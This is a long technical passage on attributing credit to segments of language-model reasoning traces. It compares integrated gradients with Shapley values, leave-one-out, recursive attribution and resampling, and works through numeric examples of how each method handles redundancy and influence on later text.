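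### Two numbers for each segment

For a segment $S$ with $N$ tokens, attribution strength and direction consistency are

$$\text{Strength}(S) = \frac{\sum_{n} |\text{IG}(o_n)|}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{Consistency}(S) = \frac{\left|\sum_{n} \text{IG}(o_n)\right|}{\sum_{n} |\text{IG}(o_n)|}$$

Consistency is 1 when all the token scores have the same sign and 0 when the positive and negative scores cancel exactly. A consistency of 0.8 means that scores of one sign make up 90% of the total absolute score.

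Here are four invented segments of four tokens each:

| Segment | Token scores | Net score | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, helpful | +0.06, −0.02, +0.03, −0.01 | +0.06 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Uniform, helpful | +0.05, +0.04, +0.02, +0.01 | +0.12 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Mixed, harmful | −0.06, +0.02, −0.03, +0.01 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Uniform, harmful | −0.05, −0.04, −0.02, −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

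In every row the absolute scores sum to 0.12, and dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives a strength of 0.06. The selection rule rejects segments whose consistency is above a limit, which is 0.8 in training. It therefore drops both uniform segments, including the one that adds most to the prediction of the correct answer, but it can keep both mixed segments, including one that lowers the prediction.

Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ reduces the advantage of long segments but doesn't remove it. Suppose one segment has 400 tokens, another has 100, and both have the same average absolute score per token. The longer segment then has twice the strength. Without the division it would have four times the strength, and dividing by $N$ would make the two equal. Wang and colleagues also tried the undivided sum and an average over the top 20% of token scores. The undivided sum performed about as well, but they preferred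 dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ because it favours long segments less.

### Why ignore the sign, and why prefer mixed signs?

Wang and colleagues use absolute values so that a useful wrong attempt can count as important even if its tokens lower the prediction. They observe that opening segments often have negative totals, although these segments typically work out what the problem is asking. A rule that looked for positive totals would throw them away. (In training they include the first and last segments whatever the scores are, so the very first segment is safe under either rule.)

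They prefer mixed signs because they think uniformly positive scores often belong to a superficial explanation of an answer the trace has already reached, and uniformly negative scores to reasoning that has gone badly wrong. They associate mixed signs with reflection, in which the model explores possibilities and eliminates errors. In support, they report that 72% of the segments that failed on consistency came after the first segment that derived the correct answer.

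Mixed signs are a doubtful test for reflection. If every token in a wrong attempt scores negative and every token in the correction that follows scores positive, the two would have mixed signs as one segment and could pass. But corrections tend to begin with phrases such as "Wait", which is where the trace is split. As two segments, each has a consistency of 1, and the rule drops both.

Signs can also be mixed by chance. If all the token scores had the same size and random signs, consistency would be above 0.8 for one in eight segments of four tokens, but only about one in 25,000 segments of 20 tokens. There is no lower limit on consistency, so a long segment whose scores were pure noise would almost always pass. Real token scores are not random, but the 0.8 limit probably still rejects short segments more readily than long ones.

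Small numerical errors in the token scores may cancel in a signed sum, but they mostly accumulate in a segment's strength, which is a sum of absolute values. A trace can therefore pass the completeness check even when the strength of some segments is partly numerical error.

### The selection rule

The rule compares segments within one trace, so it first converts each strength into a share of the total:

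$$\text{Strength}'(S_m) = \frac{\text{Strength}(S_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{Strength}(S_j)}$$

where $M$ is the number of segments. It then ranks the segments from strongest to weakest and takes as many as it needs to reach a threshold $\tau$. If $S_{\pi(i)}$ is the segment ranked $i$, the number taken is

$$k^* = \min\left\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{Strength}'(S_{\pi(i)}) \ge \tau\right\}$$

Of these $k^*$ segments, the rule keeps those with a consistency of at most $\beta$. Wang and colleagues first used $\tau = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.95$ to compare important and unimportant segments, then chose $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.8$ for training.

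An example from the paper shows how the thresholds work. The problem is to find the last three digits of a number that turns out to be $1995^2$, or 3,980,025. The trace has six segments, with shares of 22%, 8%, 6%, 14%, 37% and 13%. With $\tau = 0.7$, the rule selects the segments with 37%, 22% and 14%, which add up to 73%. With $\tau = 0.8$, it also selects the segment with 13%, a remark that 25 written with three digits is 025. Its consistency is 0.9, so it fails with a $\beta$ of 0.8 but passes with a $\beta$ of 0.95.

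The 37% goes to a passage that recomputes $1995^2$ by another method and then writes the answer in its final form. The opening segment, which first reaches the answer, gets 22%. Whether a confirmation deserves more credit than the original solution depends on what the scores are for. A reader who has the whole trace can take the answer from either passage.

Wang and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of the segments in the traces they analysed hold 80% of the total strength, and they take this as evidence that long traces are largely redundant. Some of this concentration would appear even if every token mattered equally, because long segments get higher strengths. The selected segments apparently make up only about a third of all segments but contain about 45% to 50% of the tokens, so they are longer than average.

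### Strength doesn't add up, and it depends on the cuts

Completeness applies to the signed scores but not to the strengths. In the table, the net scores of the two helpful segments sum to 0.18 and their strengths sum to 0.12, but the relation between the two sums depends on the token scores.

Normalised strengths sum to 1 because each is divided by their total, not because of completeness. They sum to 1 whether the trace raises the answer probability from 0.05 to 0.95 or leaves it at 0.95 throughout. A segment with a share of 37% therefore has 37% of the trace's total strength, but we can't infer from this how much of the rise in answer probability came from that segment, or whether the probability rose at all.

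Moving the cuts also changes the total. Suppose that a segment has $N$ tokens, each with an absolute score of $c$. Its strength is

$$\frac{cN}{\sqrt{N}} = c\sqrt{N}$$

If we cut it in half, each half has a strength of $c\sqrt{N/2}$, and together they have

$$2c\sqrt{N/2} = \sqrt{2}\; c\sqrt{N}$$

Cutting a segment into $k$ equal pieces multiplies its total strength by $\sqrt{k}$, although no token score changes. Cutting it in two, for example, increases its strength by 41%.

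This can change which text the rule selects. Suppose a trace has two segments with equal lengths and equal absolute scores, so each has a share of 50%. With $\tau = 0.7$, the rule selects both. If the model had started a new paragraph with a habitual "Wait" halfway through the later segment, the shares would be 41.4%, 29.3% and 29.3%. The uncut segment and one of the halves would total 70.7%, so the rule would leave the other half, a quarter of the trace, out of the training text, even if the "Wait" had no effect on any of the token scores.

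Signed sums do not have this problem because a segment's net score always equals the sum of its parts' net scores, however the segment is divided.

### What the scores cost

Wang and colleagues scored two sets of reasoning traces for 817 mathematics problems from the LIMO dataset. The first set was the dataset's reference traces. For the second, they sampled 32 attempts at each problem from R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B and kept the shortest correct one. Each set took about 7 GPU-hours to score, or roughly 31 seconds per trace and 0.6 seconds per step, assuming one trace per problem. A full fine-tuning run of the same model took 8 GPU-hours, so scoring a set nearly doubles the compute needed for a single run, although several runs can use the same scores.

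Scoring a trace takes only 50 gradient computations because the correct answer is the only target. $F$ is a single number even when the answer has several tokens, and one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the whole trace. To find out why the model wrote each token of the trace, we would need a separate target for each token, with its own 50 steps. A trace of 5,000 generated tokens would then take 250,000 gradient computations.

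*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain one generation of 5,000 tokens. Explaining $M$ generated tokens one by one in a context of $N$ tokens takes time proportional to $M \times N$. Memory is another limit, since a backward pass stores intermediate results for every position. In the paper's tests on a machine with 400 GB of GPU memory, integrated gradients ran out of memory on longer texts.

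### The scores describe the reader

LIMO's reference traces come from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but their scores were computed with the 7B model. The scores therefore describe how the traces affect the 7B model when it reads them. The 7B model might need a calculation spelled out that adds nothing for DeepSeek-R1, so a high score for that calculation isn't evidence of why DeepSeek-R1 wrote it. For the 7B model's own traces, the writer and the reader are at least the same model.

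Training often involves a third model. Wang and colleagues trained both the 7B model and a 1.5B version on the reference traces. They also used the 7B model's own traces to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not been trained for long reasoning. The 1.5B model therefore learned from text written by much larger models, with segments chosen for their effect on the 7B model. A step that the 7B model could work out for itself would tend to get a low score, even if it was the step the 1.5B model most needed to learn.

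## Why do adding segments in order and removing them one at a time miss contributions?

Sequential appending and leave-one-out are much simpler than integrated gradients because they need no gradients or interpolated word embeddings. Wang and colleagues give a reason not to use each test.

Wang and colleagues say that some segments contribute to the answer without immediately raising its probability. Working out what a problem asks, or trying a method that fails, may leave the model no closer to an answer, but later steps build on it. Sequential appending counts only the immediate change, so it underrates such segments. Leave-one-out removes a segment from the full trace, but the later text already contains what that segment led to, so the model can answer without it. They say that integrated gradients capture both direct and indirect influence.

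The criticism of the two tests is sound as far as it goes. It shows that a segment can contribute and still score zero, but a useless segment scores zero too, and a set-up that only repeats the question probably should. So the argument doesn't tell us how often the tests go wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that selecting segments by their gain in confidence picks only 24% of them on average, and they take this as a sign that the test neglects indirect contributions. But 24% would be the right share if only a quarter of the segments mattered. (Their own rule picks about 33%.)

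The argument also doesn't show that integrated gradients do better. To check that, we can apply all the methods to the same function.

### One function for every method

Let $v(S)$ be the answer probability when the model reads the question and only the segments in the set $S$, in their original order. Game theorists call $v$ a value function. When segment $i$ joins the set $S$, its marginal contribution is

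$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

The methods use different sets $S$:

- Sequential appending uses the segments before $i$, so it follows a single order.
- Leave-one-out uses all the other segments, so it looks only at the last step to the complete trace.
- The Shapley value averages the marginal contribution over every order in which the segments could be added.
- Integrated gradients bring all the segments in together, a little at a time. This requires a function that is also defined when segments are partly present.

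*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the value function is often the most important choice for Shapley values, because a feature's absence can be defined in several ways. An analyst can delete a segment, replace it with padding or change its numbers, and each option gives a different $v$. Two methods may therefore disagree only because they remove text in different ways. The example below uses the same $v$ for all the methods.

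### A derivation and a restatement

Suppose a trace has three segments. A sets up the problem, B derives the answer from the set-up, and C restates the result. The model can answer if it sees both A and B, or if it sees C. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 when the segment is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the answer probability be

$$f(a, b, c) = 0.1 + 0.8(ab + c - abc)$$

The last term prevents double counting when both routes to the answer are open. The probability is 0.9 if at least one route is open and 0.1 otherwise.

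With sequential appending, the probability is 0.1 at the start, 0.1 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.9 after C. B, the derivation, gets 0.8, and A and C get zero. With leave-one-out, the probability stays at 0.9 whichever segment we remove. If we remove A or B, the model still has C, the restatement, and if we remove C, it still has the derivation. All three segments score zero, although together they raised the probability by 0.8.

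For the Shapley value, we go through the six orders and note which segment raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Order of adding | Segment that raises the probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

The restatement, C, gets the credit in four of the six orders, and A and B get it in one each. The Shapley values are $0.8 \times 4/6 = 0.533$ for C and $0.8 \times 1/6 = 0.133$ each for A and B.

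For integrated gradients, we let $a = b = c = t$ and move $t$ from 0 to 1. The partial derivatives are $0.8(b - bc)$ for A, $0.8(a - ac)$ for B and $0.8(1 - ab)$ for C, so the scores are

$$\text{A and B: } \int_0^1 0.8(t - t^2)\, dt = 0.133 \qquad \text{C: } \int_0^1 0.8(1 - t^2)\, dt = 0.533$$

| Method | A: set-up | B: derivation | C: restatement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential appending | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
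| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.8 |

This supports Wang and colleagues' criticism. The set-up is necessary for the derivation, but both simple tests give it zero.

Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) forces an answer after each sentence and labels the sentence by whether the model is confident yet and whether its answer matches the final one. It keeps only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so every trace has a gain to explain. In our example, the set-up would be labelled "no-guess", which correctly describes what the model could answer at that point but doesn't show whether the derivation needed the set-up.

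### Why the Shapley value and integrated gradients agree here

The match between the last two rows of the table is an instance of a theorem that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Owen extended a value function from whole sets to partial presence:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{S} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - x_j)$$

We can read $x_i$ as the probability that segment $i$ is present, with an independent draw for each segment. Then $f$ is the average of $v$ over the sets that could result. The function is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each variable when the others are fixed. The theorem states that the Shapley value of segment $i$ is

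$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t, t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

This is the formula for integrated gradients on a straight line from $(0, \dots, 0)$ to $(1, \dots, 1)$.

To see why it holds, imagine that each segment arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When a segment arrives at time $t$, each of the others is already there with probability $t$. Because $f$ is linear in $x_i$, its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the difference between its values at $x_i = 1$ and $x_i = 0$, which is the average marginal contribution of segment $i$ when it arrives at time $t$. Integrating over $t$ averages this contribution over all arrival times, and because every order of arrival is equally likely, the result is the average over all orders.

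Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, showed that the two methods agree for every possible starting point and endpoint if and only if the function is multilinear or is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single variables.

### Why a transformer need not agree

A real model gets embeddings halfway between padding and real words, not a segment that is present with probability one half. Its output at that point doesn't have to be the average of its outputs with and without the segment. By the chain rule, we can still treat a segment as one input whose presence runs from 0 to 1, and its signed score equals the sum of its tokens' signed scores. But the model's output doesn't have to be a multilinear function of these presences.

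Suppose the restatement has almost no effect until its digits are nearly complete. We can represent this by replacing $c$ with $c^{10}$:

$$f(a, b, c) = 0.1 + 0.8(ab + c^{10} - abc^{10})$$

This function has the same values as before when each segment is either fully present or absent, because $0^{10} = 0$ and $1^{10} = 1$. Appending, leave-one-out and the Shapley value therefore give the same scores as before, but integrated gradients now give A and B 0.333 each and C 0.133. The restatement's score drops from four times the derivation's to less than half of it, although the model's answers to every real text are the same.

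The exponent is arbitrary, but strong curvature is plausible because the gradients changed a lot along the path in the model that Liu and colleagues examined. Checking whether the two methods agree on a particular trace requires computing both.

Sun and Sundararajan also describe how integrated gradients and the Shapley value are related when they disagree. We can divide each segment's change from absent to present into many small steps and shuffle the steps of all the segments together. As the steps get smaller, nearly all the shuffled paths stay close to the straight line that integrated gradients uses, and for reasonably smooth functions the average over them approaches the integrated gradients score. So integrated gradients is like a Shapley value for these small steps instead of whole segments, and its scores depend on how the model responds to partly present segments.

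### Restatements take most of the credit

In the original example, integrated gradients recover the contributions that leave-one-out misses, so redundancy no longer reduces every score to zero. But redundancy still greatly reduces the derivation's score, because the derivation shares credit with a line that only repeats its result. Whether the model could have written that line without the derivation is a separate question, which concerns the regeneration effect.

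More repetition makes this worse. With $m$ restatements, each of which is enough for the answer, the derivation's score is

$$0.8 \int_0^1 t(1 - t)^m\, dt = \frac{0.8}{(m + 1)(m + 2)}$$

With three restatements, the derivation gets 0.04, or 5% of the total gain. The set-up also gets 0.04, and each restatement gets 0.24, six times as much.

The selection rule could then miss the derivation. Suppose all five segments have the same length and strengths proportional to these scores. Each restatement has a 30% share, so the rule reaches its 70% threshold after the three restatements and never gets to the derivation. The limit on direction consistency might remove restatements whose tokens all push the same way, but this wouldn't bring the derivation back, because the rule applies that limit only after reaching the threshold.

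The difference in shares may be smaller in real traces. In Wang and colleagues' example about $1995^2$, the passage that recomputes the answer has 1.7 times the share of the segment that first reaches it, while the ratio is 4 in the example with one restatement. The later passage still has the larger share, as we would expect if repetition receives more credit.

### When every segment is necessary

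Now delete the restatement, which leaves

$$f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.8ab$$

Removing either remaining segment lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so leave-one-out gives each 0.8. The scores sum to 1.6, twice the actual gain. Sequential appending gives 0 to the set-up and 0.8 to the derivation. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give 0.4 to each segment. Sun and Sundararajan derive this equal split for a product of two variables that both start at zero.

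The leave-one-out score of the derivation is therefore 0.8 without the restatement and 0 with it, although the derivation is the same. Studies that use leave-one-out to decide whether models use their reasoning can miss contributions in this way.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 87.5% of the time. If a trace had ten such sentences, their leave-one-out scores would sum to almost nine times the largest possible change in the answer. Removing a sentence changed Kimi-K2.5's answer only 1.4% of the time, although reasoning raised its accuracy on mathematics from 2% to 96%.

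Basu and Chakraborty call o4-mini's reasoning genuine and Kimi's "scaffolding", meaning that the structure helps but the particular steps are interchangeable. The example suggests that Kimi's traces may instead repeat themselves more. This fits their second test, in which a model saw only one sentence of its reasoning. Kimi still reached its answer 91% of the time on these problems, compared with less than 2% for o4-mini. But a few restatements couldn't easily explain a rate as high as 91%, since most sentences in a solution don't contain the final answer. Perhaps Kimi solves part of the problem again from whatever sentence it sees. Either way, a leave-one-out score near zero is weak evidence that a sentence contributed nothing.

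### Testing more than one context

A natural fix is to measure a segment's effect in more than one context. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses two. The method makes small changes to the numbers in a step, forces an answer straight after it, and records how much the probability of the model's own final answer changes. It does this once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects.

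If we treat altered steps as absent, this score gives 0 to the set-up in our first example, 0.4 to the derivation and 0.4 to the restatement. The derivation works when the set-up is intact, and the restatement works when the earlier steps have failed. This score divides credit between the derivation and the restatement more fairly than integrated gradients do, but the set-up still gets 0 because the model has to answer before any later step can use the set-up.

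Zhao and colleagues found that steps from the 7B model Wang and colleagues used had an average score of about 0.03 on competition problems, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. They call steps with very low scores decorative, but some of those steps might be set-ups.

By default, the method of Wei and colleagues uses leave-one-out and fits a linear model in which each unit adds a fixed amount when it is present. They also tried removing two units at once. A linear model can't represent a product such as $ab$, but removing pairs can still reveal redundancy. In our example, removing B and C together lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. A linear model fitted to the full trace, the three single removals and the three pairs gives 0.2 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.6 to C, which is close to the Shapley value.

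In their tests on GSM8K, adding pairs improved the results by less than 1%. They measured this by removing the units that each version ranked highest and seeing how far the log-probability of later text fell. The gain could be this small even if redundancy is common, because they sampled only as many pairs as there were units. A trace with 100 units has 4,950 pairs, so a sample of 100 would probably miss the pair made up of a particular derivation and its restatement. Removing two units also does little if the trace gives the result three times.

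### Early Shapley values for chains of thought

Researchers noticed the redundancy problem before Wang and colleagues wrote about it. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, began with an experiment that changed one random number by up to 3 in a correct solution to a GSM8K problem, deleted everything after it and had a model continue from there. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 33% of the time.

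The post then examined which earlier numbers each later number depended on. Changing one number at a time was a poor test, because a model might use several copies of a value and effectively go with the majority. If three copies agree, changing one has little effect, but the Shapley value gives each copy a third of the credit.

To compute the scores, the post replaced numbers with underscores and measured the log-probability of later numbers. In one example solution, the 3 depended heavily on the "23 − 20" just before it. The scores were spread over more numbers in more capable models. Their average entropy, which measures this spread, was 0.796 for text-davinci-001, 0.967 for GPT-3.5 and 1.133 for GPT-4, equivalent to about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 equally important sources.

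This is suggestive, but it comes from a single example solution, and the post sets negative Shapley values to zero before computing the entropy. The post also acknowledges that models don't normally read text with underscores, so their behaviour may not be representative. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar worry about Shapley values in general, because the method gives a network combinations of real and missing inputs that may look nothing like its training data.

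The post also scored only numbers, because each extra input doubles the number of sets to evaluate. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation by treating each mathematical expression as one unit and sampling sets of each size instead of trying them all. It scored expressions in a prompt's worked examples, rather than in the model's own trace, and found that models tended to perform better when the prompt had more positively scored expressions.

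Sampling random orders is practical for whole segments. A hundred orders of 30 segments take about 3,000 forward runs, far more than the 50 forward and backward passes of integrated gradients, but sampling avoids half-faded words. In our example, 100 orders would estimate the restatement's contribution of 0.533 with a standard error of about 0.04.

One reader of the post objected that Shapley values assume inputs can join in any order, whereas order matters in language. This is partly a misunderstanding, because the words keep their positions in the text and only the order in which we reveal them changes. But the objection has some force. In the three-segment example, the restatement (C) gets credit only in orders that reveal it before the set-up and derivation are both in place, when a model writing from left to right would normally have no result to restate. If we keep only the two orders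 in which C comes last, A and B get 0.4 each and C gets nothing. But to choose those orders, we must already know which segments depend on which.

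## Do the scores capture influence that runs through later text?

Wang and colleagues credit integrated gradients with capturing indirect influence, yet in their introduction they describe each token's score as its direct influence on the prediction. Both descriptions can be right, because an early segment can influence the answer indirectly in at least three ways:

- It can change the model's internal states at later words, which the answer then depends on.
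- It can supply something that later text repeats, so that removing it alone makes no difference.
- It can change what the model goes on to write.

Integrated gradients include a segment's influence on the answer through the model's internal states, and they give redundant segments a share of the credit. They do not measure how a segment changes the text the model writes after it. This is a serious gap, because the set-ups and failed attempts that Wang and colleagues want to rescue probably matter mainly through their effect on that later text.

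### Influence through internal states

As a model reads a trace, it computes an internal state, a vector of numbers, for every token at every layer. Each state depends on the states of earlier tokens, so altering an early segment changes the states at later tokens even though the words there stay the same.

Suppose single numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for an early and a later segment, $h$ is the internal state at the later one, and $F$ is the output:

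$$h = x_2 + 2x_1 \qquad F = 0.1x_1 + 0.3h$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is $0.1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.7$. The 0.1 is the early segment's direct effect, and the other 0.6 passes through $h$. If $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, integrated gradients give the early segment a score of 0.7.

Leave-one-out also gives a score of 0.7, because setting $x_1$ to 0 and running the model again changes $h$ too. It would miss the 0.6 only if we reused the stored value of $h$. So this kind of indirect influence is no reason to prefer integrated gradients. Redundancy is a better reason, as the example of the derivation and its restatement showed.

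### Influence on what the model writes

Let $s$ be a segment, $s'$ its replacement, and $r$ a continuation, meaning all the reasoning that the model writes afterwards. The question and the earlier text stay the same, so we can leave them out of the notation. Let $P(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the model writes $r$ after $s$, and $A(s, r)$ the answer probability once it has both. If the model is free to finish its reasoning, the probability that it reaches the correct answer is

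$$V(s) = \sum_r P(r \mid s)\, A(s, r)$$

Replacing the segment changes both factors. We can separate the two changes by adding and subtracting $\sum_r P(r \mid s)\, A(s', r)$:

$$V(s) - V(s') = \underbrace{\sum_r P(r \mid s)\big[A(s, r) - A(s', r)\big]}_{\text{reading}} + \underbrace{\sum_r \big[P(r \mid s) - P(r \mid s')\big] A(s', r)}_{\text{writing}}$$

The left side is the regeneration effect. The fixed-trace effect is the square bracket in the reading part, evaluated only for the continuation in the trace, and it includes nothing from the writing part.

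The same is true of integrated gradients. They differentiate $A(s, r)$ for that one continuation, and $P(r \mid s)$ does not appear in that function. Moving along the path fades the original continuation in or out, but the model never writes a different one. Using more steps or a better baseline would not change this.

A problem from Bogdan and colleagues shows how much influence the scores could miss. The question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which makes 20, but 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero of the whole number doesn't count. In one trace, the model was on course to answer 20 until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. That led it to 19.

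Suppose that only two continuations are possible: the decimal conversion, and a recount that again uses four digits for each 6. These probabilities are invented:

| | Model writes the conversion | Correct answer after the conversion | Correct answer after the recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the proposal | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Without the proposal | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

With the proposal, the model reaches the correct answer with probability $0.80 \times 0.97 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.786$. Without it, the probability is $0.10 \times 0.96 + 0.90 \times 0.04 = 0.132$. The regeneration effect is 0.654, of which reading contributes 0.01 and writing 0.644. If the trace contains the conversion, the fixed-trace effect is $0.97 - 0.96 = 0.01$.

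To compute integrated gradients, let $x$ be the presence of the proposal and $y$ the presence of the conversion. Suppose also that the answer probability is 0.10 whenever the conversion is absent, with or without the proposal. The simplest function that fits is

$$f(x, y) = 0.10 + 0.86y + 0.01xy$$

Along the straight-line path, the proposal gets a score of $\int_0^1 0.01t\, dt = 0.005$ and the conversion gets 0.865. The proposal's score is even smaller than its fixed-trace effect, although the model would usually have got the answer wrong without the proposal.

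Wang and colleagues rank segments by absolute token scores, which could be larger than 0.005 if positive and negative scores cancel. But those scores don't depend on the 0.80 or the 0.10 either. A real model uses the same weights for reading and writing, so segments that strongly affect later text may still tend to score highly. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this correlation, so it would need to be tested.

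### When the reasoning takes the credit

The same problem arises when we attribute an answer to the question instead of to parts of the trace. Pan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a retrieval task with a chain of variables. One statement sets X1 to a number, another sets X2 to X1, and so on, with irrelevant text in between. The model answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. They then attributed its answers with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers whose rules are meant to preserve the total score from layer to layer.

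With reasoning, the model's own reasoning tokens received more than 90% of the attribution, up from about 80%. Pan and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of key input tokens that rank in the top 10% of all input tokens, which fell from 26% to under 10%. They excluded the model's own tokens from this ranking, so the drop was not caused by those tokens filling the top places. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so AttnLRP did no better than chance at finding the statements behind the answer.

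This pilot used a single example, so the exact figures mean little. The main experiments used 100 correctly answered examples for each version of the task, and AttnLRP recovered 17% to 23% of the key tokens, which is better than chance but still poor.

Pan and colleagues could not run the comparison for integrated gradients, which ran out of memory on most examples. Their result may still apply to it, because the result seems to depend on the text more than on the method. Once the reasoning states the value, the model can copy it from there, and a method that explains the prediction from this fixed text will tend to credit that statement. Similarly, when a trace is divided into segments, late segments can get credit that belongs to early ones. This happened with integrated gradients in the three-segment example, where the restatement got most of the credit. But we can't assume the same pattern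 in real models. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave most of the credit to the earliest tokens, so early segments could instead get too much.

### Tracing the credit back

One remedy is recursive attribution: attribute the answer to the text before it, then attribute the important parts of that text to what came before them. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, first scores all earlier tokens for their contribution to the answer. It then makes the reasoning tokens the new target, each weighted by its score, and repeats the process. Let $w^{(k)}$ be the scores of the input tokens in round $k$, and $\rho_k$ the share of that round's attribution that goes to reasoning tokens. The final scores are

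$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

Suppose the first round gives 10% to the question and 90% to the reasoning. If the next round traces 40% of the reasoning's share back to the question, the question's total becomes $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.46$.

FlashTrace measures each token's contribution without using gradients. At each layer, it calculates how much smaller the vector representing the target would be without that contribution. It first adds up the vectors of the whole target, so one pass can cover thousands of target tokens. For a target of 5,000 tokens, this took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest rival method.

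On the variable-tracking tasks, FlashTrace recovered 51% to 76% of the key tokens, while the non-recursive method it builds on recovered 14% to 25%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from recursion. Pan and colleagues tested recursion separately on MorehopQA, a set of questions that need several steps. They deleted the highest-scoring input tokens first and measured how fast the probability of the model's original output fell. They used two versions of this test, and lower scores are better on both. One round of recursion changed the score from 0.127 to 0.128 on one version and from 0.209 to 0.205 on the other. These differences are tiny, although Pan and colleagues call the improvement significant. Much of the reasoning in this dataset was under 250 tokens, so recursion might help more on longer traces.

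Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested recursion with integrated gradients. For each sentence the model wrote, they scored the influence of all earlier sentences, set negative scores to zero, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They then added up the influence along every route from the prompt to the answer. In a similar deletion test, adding recursion to integrated gradients improved the results in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 13%.

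They also added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and checked whether the attribution was spread evenly over the relevant ones. On this test, recursion improved integrated gradients for the two smaller models and made them very slightly worse for the two larger ones. So ordinary integrated gradients seem to miss some influence that passes through the written reasoning, but recursion recovers only a modest amount of it by these measures.

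Recursion also captures only part of the writing effect. It can reflect that the proposal made the conversion more likely, but it cannot account for the recount, which is not in the trace. Suppose the alternative to the conversion were another sound method, after which the answer probability was 0.95. The model would then reach the correct answer with probability 0.966 with the proposal and 0.951 without it. The regeneration effect would drop from 0.654 to 0.015, but the recursive score would not change. The deletion tests would also miss the difference, because they measure the probability of the original output, not whether a new output would be correct.

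Removing negative scores causes another problem, since a segment that made the model less likely to write a crucial step would get zero instead of a negative score. Walker and Ewetz remove negative scores because signed scores become unstable as they pass through the graph, and FlashTrace's scores can't be negative.

One could apply recursion to a trace of 30 segments by using the log-probability of each whole segment as a target. With 50 steps for each segment and 50 for the answer, this takes 1,550 gradient computations instead of 50. At the 0.6 seconds per step estimated earlier, that is about 15 minutes per trace, or somewhat less because early segments have less text before them.

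### Having the model write the rest again

The most direct way to measure a segment's effect on later text is to let the model write that text again. Bogdan and colleagues did this with DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that a sentence could affect the outcome. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem and had the model write 100 continuations from the start of every sentence.

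A sentence's score compares the final answers that follow it with those that follow a different sentence in the same place. Because the model often writes much the same sentence again, the comparison uses only replacements whose meaning differs enough, judged by sentence-embedding similarity. The score is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It measures how much a sentence changes the answers, not whether it improves them, so finding the signed regeneration effect requires comparing the shares of correct answers instead.

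Resampling identified sentence 13 as important in the base-16 problem. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal this, because the model had only proposed the conversion, not carried it out. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that calculations matter less than plans under resampling because earlier sentences may already have determined the calculations. In a summary of the work, Bogdan and Macar warn that people who only read a trace will often miss its most important sentences.

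Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with a measure that keeps the text fixed. In the same traces, they blocked all later tokens from attending to a sentence and recorded how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The correlation with the resampling results was positive in 19 of the 20 traces but averaged only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Still, a fixed-text measure can rank sentences very differently from resampling. Blocking attention also differs from integrated gradients, and these correlations concern effects on later sentences rather than on the answer.

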